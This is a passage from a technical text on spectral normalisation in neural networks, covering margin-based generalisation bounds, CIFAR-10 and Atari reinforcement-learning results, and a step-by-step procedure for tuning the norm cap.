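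### Does a smaller norm improve generalisation?

The best-known theoretical argument that it does comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. For a network with 1-Lipschitz activations, their bound on the test error is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\hat R_\gamma + \frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_i \sigma(W^i)\left(\sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma(W^i)}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

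The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples. $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples whose margin is at most $\gamma$, $B$ is the typical length of an input, and $r_i$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W^i$. The bound contains the product of spectral norms divided by the margin, as in a robustness certificate. Normalisation lowers the bound only if the margins shrink less than the norms.

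The bound is far too loose to predict an error rate. For ten orthogonal layers of width 512, the product is 1 and the bracket with its exponent is about 16,000. With 50,000 examples, the middle term is about 72 times $B/\gamma$, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful instead for comparing networks. Bartlett and colleagues found that Lipschitz constants and the gap between training and test error rose together when they replaced true labels with random ones.

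Béthune and colleagues derive a guarantee that does not depend on the network's size, provided the classifier abstains when its score is below a margin $m$. They conclude that a 1-Lipschitz network can be arbitrarily large without risking overfitting. The guarantee is too weak to support this in practice, because the number of examples it requires grows with a quantity of at least $(1/m)^d$ for inputs with $d$ values in a ball of radius 1. With $m = 0.5$ and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, $(1/m)^d$ is about 10⁹²⁵. The networks that memorised random labels or robustly fitted the training set show that overfitting remains possible with real datasets.

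Experiments on clean accuracy are more encouraging. The table compares Liang and Huang's CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for clipping the singular values of the convolutions with those for the best of four weight decay settings.

| Network | No limit | Clipped at 2.0 | Clipped at 1.5 | Clipped at 1.0 | Clipped at 0.5 | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 87.6 | 91.7 |
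| ResNet-18 | 93.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 94.4 |

Clipping raised accuracy in three of the four networks, by up to 2.1 points, but weight decay did at least as well in all four. The three that improved are networks that normally contain batch normalisation, so clipping may not have made their functions smoother. It may instead have changed how the optimiser updated the weights.

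### A benefit from optimisation

Evidence for this explanation comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) applied a cap of 1 to only the layer before the output in networks that learn to play Atari games. DQN estimates the future reward of each action, C51 estimates the whole distribution of that reward, and Rainbow adds several improvements to C51. A score of 100 corresponds to human play.

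| Agent | Mean score over 54 games | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 358 | 119 |
| DQN, one layer normalised | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51, one layer normalised | 1,073 | 248 |
| Rainbow, published result | 855 | 227 |

Normalising one layer raised C51's score above Rainbow's without changing the learning algorithm or its settings. A few games dominate the mean, but scores fell in only 3 of the 54 games for DQN and 11 for C51.

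To find out whether smoothness was responsible, Gogianu and colleagues trained 2,400 agents on simplified versions of the games and recorded the steepest slope each network reached during play. Smoothness and performance were only weakly related, and some normalised networks were steeper than the ordinary ones they outperformed. A gradient penalty, which also enforces smoothness, at best had no effect. The researchers then left the network's function unnormalised and changed only its parameter updates to imitate the effect of normalisation, which recovered most of the benefit. Normalisation divides the weights by their spectral norm, so the gradient shrinks as the raw weights grow, which acts like an automatic reduction of the step size.

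Normalising every layer made the agents perform worse. The $1/x$ objection applies here because a value network has to predict amounts of reward, which can change abruptly between almost identical screens. In Pong, for example, a movement that makes no difference at one moment can lose the point at the next.

### A tuning procedure

No formula gives the right bound. Newhouse and colleagues relied on sweeps, and the useful range depends on the purpose. For certification, one can fix every layer's norm at 1 and tune the temperature or margin instead. For resistance to attacks or better generalisation, $c$ itself needs a sweep:

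1. Train the network without a limit and measure the true norm of each layer, including any batch normalisation that follows it. The largest norm is the top of the useful range for a cap.
2. Choose values by their effect on the whole network. For ten plain layers, $c$ = 1, 1.26, 1.58 and 2 give product bounds of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. In shallow networks, steps from 0.5 to 4 by factors of about 1.4 are reasonable.
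3. For uncertainty estimates with residual blocks, include values below 1, where the lower limit on distances holds for single-layer branches, and looser ones up to about 10. SNGP's image models used 6.
4. Train at least three networks per value with the same schedule, and retune the learning rate for the best two or three values.
5. Select $c$ on validation data by the measure that matters in use, such as accuracy under a strong attack or log-likelihood. If OOD detection guides the choice, the foreign images should differ from those in the final test.

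For each run, it helps to record training and validation accuracy, the measured layer norms, the margins divided by the Lipschitz bound, and how often the cap was active. In residual networks, it also helps to measure the distance between two images after a block's branch, divided by their distance before it. If this ratio is 0.02 in each of ten blocks, the blocks together can change a distance by at most about 22%, so each block is close to the identity and the network's depth contributes little.

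| Observation | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training error stays high, but falls when the temperature rises | The loss demands larger margins than the data allow | Keep the higher temperature, leave $c$ alone |
| Training error stays high at every temperature, and most layers are at the cap | Bound too tight | Raise $c$ or use layers that preserve gradients |
| Residual blocks stay close to the identity, and accuracy is poor | Bound too tight | Raise $c$ |
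| Training certificates are good, test certificates poor | Too little data | Add data or augmentation |
| Estimated norms never reach the cap | Bound too loose | Lower $c$ below the measured norms |
| Layers are at the cap, but results do not change with $c$ | Batch normalisation may be undoing the limit | Limit the merged layer |

A cap that is never active has no effect on training, so any difference in accuracy between the capped and uncapped networks comes from run-to-run variation. If the code always sets the norm to $c$, the constraint is always active. In that case, the bound is too loose if the network's measured slopes and margins match those of the unconstrained network.
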